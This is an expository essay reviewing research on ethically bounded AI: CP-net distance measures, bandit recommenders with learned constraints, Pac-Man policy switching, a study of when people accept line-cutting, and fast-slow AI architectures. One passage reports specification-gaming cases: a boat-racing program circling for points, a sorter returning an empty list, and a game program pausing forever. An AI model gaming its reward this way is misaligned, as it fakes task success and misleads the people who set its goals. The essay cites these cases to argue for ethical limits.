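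I-CPD doesn't need a shared ordering. The weight of a differing line is 2^(m − 1 − q + c), where c is the number of features that depend directly on that line's feature. The paper's formula for the largest total counts each feature once, but it should count every line in each table. Otherwise, completely reversing the fish-and-wine tables would give a distance of 6/5.

Loreggia and colleagues also linked O-CPD to social choice. They proved that when voters decide yes-or-no features one at a time by plurality, the winner is also the favourite in the nearest set of CP-nets on which everyone agrees completely.

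Both approximations err only because of incomparable pairs, and CP-nets whose features are all independent have the most of those, so the driver's three features are a hard test. Suppose a second driver agrees with the ethical ordering on two of the features and reverses the third. Of the 28 pairs of outcomes, the two CP-nets rank ten the same way and four in opposite ways. Another ten are ranked in one and incomparable in the other, and the last four are incomparable in both. The exact distance is (4 + 10 × 0.5) / 24 = 9/24, whichever feature the driver reverses.

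For I-CPD, each feature has weight 4 out of a total of 12, which gives 1/3. For O-CPD, the weight is 16, 8 or 4 out of 28, depending on the feature's place in the order. The same formulas give the figures for nine independent features:

| Features | Position of the reversed one | Exact distance | I-CPD | O-CPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | first | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.571 |
| 3 | second | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.286 |
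| 3 | third | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.143 |
| 9 | first | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.501 |
| 9 | ninth | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.002 |

If the ethical threshold is 0.35, a driver with one reversed preference out of three fails on the exact distance and passes on I-CPD. On O-CPD, the driver fails if the feature with the reversed preference is listed first and passes otherwise. Since the features are independent, they can be listed in any order, so the person who lists them decides the result. With nine features, reversing the preference on the last one hardly changes O-CPD.

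The exact distance has a problem too, because it is the same for a driver who won't brake for animals and one who won't dip the headlights. CP-nets don't record how much worse one fault is than another, so the distance between them can't reflect it. A designer who uses O-CPD could put the most serious matters first, but only if the dependencies allow that order, and a reversal counts half as much with each step down the list.

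Preferences can also have a low distance from the ethical ordering and still include a seriously unethical one. With nine features and a threshold of 0.3, a driver whose only unethical preference is to run over animals passes the first test, even when the distance is computed exactly. The program then follows all the driver's preferences, including that one. A separate rule against decisions that break certain constraints, like the ethical laws in the 2016 plan, would prevent this.

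### Tests on random CP-nets

Loreggia and colleagues had no suitable data from real people, so they generated 1,000 random CP-nets for each number of features from two to nine. At nine features, computing the exact distance took about 33 seconds for one pair of CP-nets, while the approximations took 27 milliseconds.

To test accuracy, they took three CP-nets at a time and asked which of two was closer to the third. On O-legal CP-nets, O-CPD gave a different answer from the exact distance in about 9% of cases, and I-CPD did so in about 13%. Both did better than two simple baselines that only compare the tables line by line. This is reasonable for ranking people by how close they are to a reference, but applying a threshold requires the distance itself to be accurate.

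The paper reports an average error in the distance of no more than 10%, but its formula lets overestimates and underestimates cancel out. In the three-feature example, O-CPD is 52% too high when the reversed feature comes first, 24% too low when it comes second and 62% too low when it comes third. Those errors average −11%, which greatly understates how inaccurate the approximation is for any one driver.

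In *CPMETRIC* (Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues, 2018), the same four researchers then trained a neural network to estimate the distance. They gave it pairs of random CP-nets, each described by its graph and a list of preference statements, along with the exact distance between them. The CP-nets had three to seven features, and for most sizes the researchers trained the network on 900 CP-nets and tested it on 100 others. That is a tiny sample, since there are more than 5 × 10^40 different CP-nets with seven yes-or-no features.

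The network estimated the distance faster and more accurately than I-CPD. With seven features, its average error was about 0.025, against 0.037 for I-CPD, and it took 0.14 milliseconds to compare three CP-nets, against 4.65. Its advantage was less clear when it only had to place the distance in one of ten equal intervals. With four features, it was off by about a quarter of an interval on average, and I-CPD by almost half. With seven features, two of the network's three versions were slightly more accurate than I-CPD (off by 0.326 and 0.327 intervals, against 0.334), and the third was less accurate (0.383).

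Random pairs of CP-nets also tend to be a moderate distance apart. Very small distances are rare in the training data, yet a strict ethical threshold would lie in that range. The tests used only artificial CP-nets, so they can't show whether a person with a small distance behaves more ethically than one with a large distance.

### Values and preferences

A more basic objection is that values are not preferences at all. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued this in 2024 against what they call the "preferentist" approach to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) built on their critique by examining 94 research papers on alignment. Most never defined values and used preferences in their place, which risks reducing complex ideas that depend on their cultural setting to binary choices. *Beyond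 Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) also criticises the assumption that a machine aligned with preferences is therefore aligned with values.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the work on CP-nets. The work keeps the ethical ordering separate from what people like, so popularity doesn't make a preference ethical. A CP-net can also leave two outcomes incomparable when the values behind them can't be traded off, so the work doesn't treat ethics as maximising a single number.

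But the ethical ordering still has the form of a preference ordering, and in the tests it consisted entirely of binary choices. A table can record that braking for animals is better than not braking, but not why. The table for braking doesn't cover a new feature, such as whether to swerve, whereas someone who understood why animals matter could work out an answer.

Conditional tables can still represent some moral structure that a plain list of rules misses. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020), which Rossi co-wrote, deals with obligations that arise only when someone has broken another obligation. In the paper's imaginary Cattown, dogs are forbidden, but a house that has a dog must have a fence, and a house without a dog must not have a fence. Contracts contain similar clauses, such as a duty to pay a penalty for late delivery.

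Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, can't express the rule about fences. It counts something as obligatory if it holds in every perfect world, and in Cattown's perfect worlds there are no dogs and so no fences. A CP-net can also rank imperfect worlds. In this one, no dog is better than a dog, and a fence is better than no fence only if there is a dog. The resulting order, from best to worst, is no dog and no fence, no dog but a fence, a dog with a fence, and a dog without a fence.

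The dog automatically counts for more than the fence, just as the main course counted for more than the wine. That priority is appropriate here, because building a fence shouldn't make up for having the dog.

CP-nets can also separate two kinds of permission. Cattown's rules explicitly allow people to have a cat or not, so the CP-net expresses indifference between the two. The rules don't mention bobcats, so outcomes with and without a bobcat are incomparable. A resident who wants a bobcat can argue that nobody has forbidden it, and the mayor can answer that nobody has allowed it. The Kendall tau distance would penalise a preference about bobcats, and its definition doesn't cover indifference about cats. It would need changes before it could measure how far a resident departs from these rules.

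Calegari and colleagues call their work a preliminary exploration. The same five researchers continued it in *How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets* (Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues, 2022). Their logic covers only simple conditional rules, which somebody has to write. In Cattown, the mayor writes them, guided by what most residents want, and the few dog lovers have to comply.

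## Learning ethical limits from examples and human judgments

Rossi and Mattei wanted machines to be able to learn ethical limits from examples as well as from rules, because people can't always write the rules down. The mayor of Cattown could, but parents often can't list what makes a film unsuitable, even if they know at once that it is. Rossi and Mattei use "ethically bounded AI" to mean a system that may choose how to reach a goal, but only within limits that come from ethical principles.

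They show why a goal alone is not enough by citing cases collected by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A boat-racing program went in circles, hitting the same targets, because that scored more points than racing. A sorting program returned an empty list, which its evaluation counted as sorted. Another program paused its game forever so that it could not lose.

Rossi and Mattei proposed a modular design, in which the goal and the limits can use different techniques. A hospital might write its limits as rules and let a program learn its goal from data, or the other way round. Their two examples each use a single technique for both parts. The two-threshold method uses CP-nets, and a recommender, described below, learns from data. Mixing techniques is harder because the distance between CP-nets only compares one CP-net with another. Rossi and Mattei had no measure of how far a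 learned policy departs from a written rule, and no procedure for when it departs too far.

Rossi and Mattei left two other problems open. The first is that several systems may each stay within their ethical limits but break them in combination. For example, one device might share a patient's postcode and another the date of birth, and the two facts together could identify the patient. The second is who decides which principles machines should follow. Ethical principles differ between cultures and change over time, and human principles may not suit machines, which lack the guilt and empathy that help people to behave well. Rossi and Mattei wanted consumer groups, policymakers and the people affected to have a say, but they did not propose a way to settle disagreements among these groups.

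### A recommender with two policies

Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) present the recommender in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*. The recommender solves a contextual bandit problem, in which a program is repeatedly given a situation, picks one of several actions and learns the reward for that action only. It must therefore balance trying new actions against repeating those that have produced high rewards.

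The program first goes through a teaching phase. It picks actions, and a teacher replies that each one is allowed or forbidden. From these replies it learns to estimate how acceptable an action is. Then the teacher leaves, and the program learns from rewards alone which actions people like. It gives each action the score

σ × (estimated reward) + (1 − σ) × (estimated acceptability)

and picks the highest. The designer sets σ, between 0 and 1.

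In the main test, the program received one film at a time and chose which of 100 users to recommend it to. Suppose it received a horror film. Recommending it to a teenager who would love it has an estimated reward of 0.9 but an acceptability of only 0.1. Recommending it to an adult who quite likes horror has an estimated reward of 0.6 and an acceptability of 0.9.

| σ | Score for the teenager | Score for the adult | Recommended to |
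|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | adult |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.825 | adult |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | adult |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.675 | teenager |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | teenager |

The choice changes at a σ of about 0.73. As with weighted soft constraints, a high value for either reward or acceptability can make up for a low value for the other, so a large enough reward can outweigh the ethical limit. If the program had learned the limit perfectly, with an acceptability of 0 for every forbidden action and 1 for every allowed one, no reward could make it choose a forbidden action while σ stayed below 0.5. Above 0.5, a large enough reward could.

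Balakrishnan and colleagues used real film ratings and estimated the missing ones. They gave the users random ages that matched the US population and made up a table of the genres forbidden to each age group. The results are for 50,000 recommendations made after 50,000 teaching examples. Regret is the average shortfall from the best possible reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Program | Average regret | Violations |
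|---|---|---|
| Knows the constraints in advance | 0.220 | 0 |
| σ = 0 | 0.288 | 322 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.242 | 349 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.224 | 525 |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.212 | 2,198 |
| σ = 1 | 0.182 | 23,390 |

Lowering σ from 1 to 0.5 removed about 98% of the violations and raised regret by 0.042. Regret rose nearly as much, by 0.038, for the program that was given the constraints, so almost all of the increase came from having the limits and very little from learning them by example.

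The program in this table chose its own teaching examples with the same bandit method that it later used for recommendations. Random examples taught the limits better, probably because a program that picks examples likely to be approved sees too few forbidden cases. After 100,000 random examples, the program with σ set to 0.25 made no violations. Its regret was 0.222, against 0.229 for the program that knew the constraints, but this advantage means little because the informed program's regret varied from 0.207 to 0.229 between runs, even though it doesn't use teaching examples.

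The test was fairly easy. The constraints depended only on age and genre, and the program had access to both, whereas a real parent's objections may not follow genre labels. The program also had 100 users to choose from, so there was usually someone else who would enjoy the film.

A second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, was harder. The researchers added two invented patient characteristics and forbade the drug for anyone who had both. The program was rewarded for prescribing the usual correct dose, so obeying the limit always reduced its reward. With σ at 0.25, its regret was about the same as that of the program that was given the constraint, but it made about 75 violations per 1,000 decisions. That rate might be tolerable for films, but not for a drug that sends tens of thousands of Americans to emergency rooms every year.

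### Switching between policies in Pac-Man

*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) extended the method from single recommendations to long series of choices that affect one another, such as those a driver or a robot makes. The researchers tested it on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. After swallowing a special capsule, the player can eat the ghosts for a short time, at 200 points each. The researchers made eating ghosts the forbidden act.

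The program had to infer this rule from watching 100 games. It used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. Another program, which the researchers had trained to avoid eating ghosts, played these games. It made a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error.

The learned rewards included a heavy penalty for eating a ghost. A policy trained on them averaged 1,269 points and 0.03 ghosts eaten per game. Another policy, trained on the ordinary score, averaged 1,676 points. A bandit algorithm then chose which policy would make the move at each step. A parameter λ sets the weight of the constraint, from 0 (the constraint is ignored) to 1 (only the constraint counts).

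The number of ghosts the program ate fell abruptly as λ rose, from many at 0.215 or below to almost none above 0.22. A designer therefore cannot count on a middling λ to make the program eat only a few ghosts. Rough arithmetic explains the drop. After rescaling, the learned penalty for eating a ghost is about 930 points and the gain in the game is 200, and the two balance when λ is about 0.18. The bandit also takes later play into account, which may explain why the drop came at a slightly higher λ.

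At moderate values of λ, the bandit used the constraint policy whenever a ghost was edible and the score policy otherwise. Noothigattu and colleagues value this because an observer can always see which policy is in control, although the reasons for a particular move may be unclear. However, the researchers had already singled out ghosts as important, which left the program to learn that eating them was bad. The bandit's only information about the game was the distance to the nearest edible ghost, and the number of ghosts eaten was one of just four quantities the learned rewards could depend on.

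*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) considers whether the constraint policy should be called "ethical". One reason against doing so is that the learned rewards also favour winning and penalise losing, so the policy mixes avoiding the forbidden act with ordinary good play. The demonstrations showed both without marking which part was ethical.

### When people accept that someone breaks a rule

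Even a perfectly learned limit can be too rigid. For example, people would still let an ambulance into a park that bans vehicles. In *Building ethically aligned AI*, Rossi (2019) described an IBM and MIT project that was collecting data on how people switch between ethical theories, so that engineers could build something similar into machines.

One result was *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), a study by nine researchers, including Rossi, Loreggia and Mattei. The researchers asked people when they would let someone break a familiar rule, "no cutting in line".

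Awad and colleagues started from the dual-process theory of moral judgment, which builds on a distinction popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). On the usual account, people use fast thinking to apply moral rules such as "no stealing" and slow thinking to weigh consequences. Awad and colleagues proposed that people also use slow thinking to decide when to override a rule. Sometimes they compare outcomes, as when someone shoves a stranger out of the path of a train. At other times they consider what people would agree to. For example, taking coffee from a colleague's desk may be fine if the colleague would consent and might do the same next week.

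The study concentrated on universalization, a test of agreement in which a person judges an action by considering what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Cutting in line to replace a dropped spoon passes, because the line would hardly slow down if everyone with a dropped spoon did it, but cutting in to get a sandwich sooner fails, because there would be no line if everyone who wanted food sooner did that.

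The researchers recruited 407 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined a line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check. There were 25 scenarios in all. At the deli, for example, one customer wanted tap water, another was diabetic and urgently needed sugar, and a technician had come to repair the oven. At the airport, one traveller's flight left in 20 minutes and another's in three hours.

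For each scenario, participants judged whether it was acceptable to cut in line, yes or no. They also rated how much better or worse off cutting would leave the first, middle and last person in the line, everyone in the line together, and the person cutting. They were then asked what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in line, and how likely the situation was. Half the participants gave their ratings before their verdicts and half afterwards. The order made no detectable difference in any scenario.

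Approval varied by degrees from one scenario to the next, so people did not seem to follow a simple rule. An obvious refinement, that people may cut in line if they don't want what the others are waiting for, didn't explain the pattern either. The universalization rating was more closely related to the verdicts than any other rating.

The benefit to the person cutting in line appeared to have no influence, which is odd because the two travellers differ mainly in how urgently they need to get through. This may be because the researchers compared participants within each scenario. They found that participants who thought the benefit was larger were not more lenient than others judging the same scenario. Urgency could still explain why participants approved of some scenarios more than others.

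The evidence for two kinds of thinking is also indirect. Awad and colleagues inferred slow thinking from the link between ratings and verdicts, and fast thinking partly from differences between verdicts at the airport and those elsewhere. But the reasons for cutting in line were different at the airport too, so the place itself may not have mattered. Awad and colleagues say it will take more experiments to be certain that universalization is a slow process.

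### Extending CP-nets to moral judgments

An ordinary CP-net doesn't represent this kind of reasoning well. Awad and colleagues imagine John, who never lets anyone cut in front of him at the airport and elsewhere lets people cut only if he is on time. His decision depends on whether he is at an airport or a deli, but he isn't choosing between the two. A CP-net can leave location unranked, but it can't store John's estimate of how much a delay would hurt the last person in line.

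The researchers therefore defined SEP-nets, which have three layers. Scenario variables describe the situation, and nobody ranks their values. Evaluation variables hold numerical estimates, such as the harm to the last person. Preference variables have the usual tables, which can now depend on the other two layers. An arrow directly from the scenario to the verdict represents fast thinking, and a path through the evaluations represents slow thinking. Two outcomes are comparable only if they have the same scenario and evaluations.

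The simpler version, SEP-Table, predicts a participant's verdict by looking up, for each of their ratings, what most people with a similar rating said about that scenario. It then takes the majority of these results, leaving out the one for the benefit to the person cutting. The other version, SEP-SVM, replaces the lookup with support vector machines, a standard method for sorting cases into two classes.

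In a short summary with the same main title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) compare both versions with ordinary machine learning:

| Model | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-Table | 78.7% | 0.02 s |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 78.7% | 0.11 s |
| SEP-SVM | 78.3% | 0.26 s |
| Random forest (decision trees) | 76.5% | 0.30 s |
| VORACE (neural networks) | 71.7% | 182 s |
| Single support vector machine | 71.2% | 6.2 s |

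According to the summary's abstract, the model outperforms standard methods, but SEP-Table only ties with XGBoost on accuracy. Its advantages are that it trains faster and that a person can read its tables. The other figures in the summary imply that about 58% of all verdicts went the same way, so a program that always gave the more common answer would be right that often. A more informative comparison would be with a program that gives the majority verdict for each scenario and ignores the ratings. Without that comparison, the results don't show how much the model of slow thinking contributes.

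SEP-Table also has a separate lookup for each of the 25 scenarios, so it can't be applied to a new one. People can judge a new excuse immediately, and the researchers wanted to capture that flexibility. The model needs the participant's own ratings too, which a robot guarding a line would have to guess.

Even if the predictions were more accurate, a machine that followed them might not act ethically. Awad and colleagues call their work descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right rather than what is right. If participants had been harsher on customers with foreign accents, the most accurate model would have been harsher on those customers too. With CP-nets, a designer can keep the ethical ordering separate from people's preferences. Building that ordering from survey answers removes much of the separation, unless someone checks the answers against a standard from outside the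 survey. A machine could still use such predictions for more modest purposes, such as checking whether the people around it will object to what it is about to do.

### Fast and slow thinking in machines

Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking also suggested a way to combine rules with learned models. In the keynote talk *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, Rossi and Loreggia (2019) pointed out that slow thinking in people monitors the ethics of fast thinking, which would otherwise follow intuition and preference. A machine could do the same, using machine learning for preferences and symbolic logic for ethics. Its slow part would solve new problems and save the solutions, and its fast part would learn from them. Rossi and Loreggia wondered whether a machine with enough memory might eventually do without the slow part.

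Rossi and others turned the idea into an architecture called SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI". A fast solver produces an answer and a confidence estimate. A "metacognitive" module then accepts the answer or calls a slow solver, depending on the expected quality, the time available and whether the likely improvement is worth the extra computation.

*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, as the slow one. Both are small, with eight billion parameters each. The metacognitive module checks each of the language model's answers and returns feedback on what is wrong. The language model gets up to 15 tries before the reasoning model takes over.

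One task was to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points have the same colour. On graphs with 25 points, the combined system solved 42% of the problems, compared with 2% for the reasoning model alone. In a set of faulty programs, the combined system repaired 70% of those in Python and 73% of those in C++, compared with 37% and 40%. Passing on the language model's failed attempts helped the reasoning model repair programs but made it worse at colouring graphs, possibly because one bad colour can mean starting again.

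The comparison gave the combined system an advantage, because it learned exactly which connections or software tests had failed and could try again. The reasoning model alone had no such help. So the experiment shows the value of a reliable checker at least as much as the value of combining fast and slow thinking. Such checkers are rare in ethics. A program can count connected points that share a colour, but it has no similar way to determine whether a diabetic customer may go first.

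Other researchers have also used the architecture. In *Dual Process Motion Planning*, Yan, Fabiano and Abate (2026) applied it to simulated robots that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. A neural network proposes a path, and if the path fails a safety check, a slower mathematical solver searches for one instead. The solver's successful paths become training data for the network. The researchers report consistent gains in efficiency and accuracy on several kinds of obstacle course.

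Neither system includes ethical limits. If the robot planner's slow solver runs out of time, the planner uses the network's best proposal, even though that proposal has already failed the check. If the check included an ethical limit, the planner could then act on a proposal already shown to break that limit, so doing nothing would have to be one of the options.

### Pairwise comparisons and the Borda rule

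Language models now learn from human judgments on a much larger scale, through training that can resemble a voting rule. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a method called direct preference optimization makes the preferred answers more probable. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, links this method to the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. The more often an answer would beat a random alternative from the original model, the more training raises its probability, provided that the pairs are a fair sample of the model's answers and a standard statistical model fits people's choices. This win rate is a form of Borda score. Suppose three people rank answers A, B, C in that order, and two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, but B has seven points and A has six, so training would favour B. Without C in the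 comparisons, it would favour A. The link to the Borda count can fail if developers show long or controversial answers too often, if different groups of people judge different pairs, or if preferences form a cycle.
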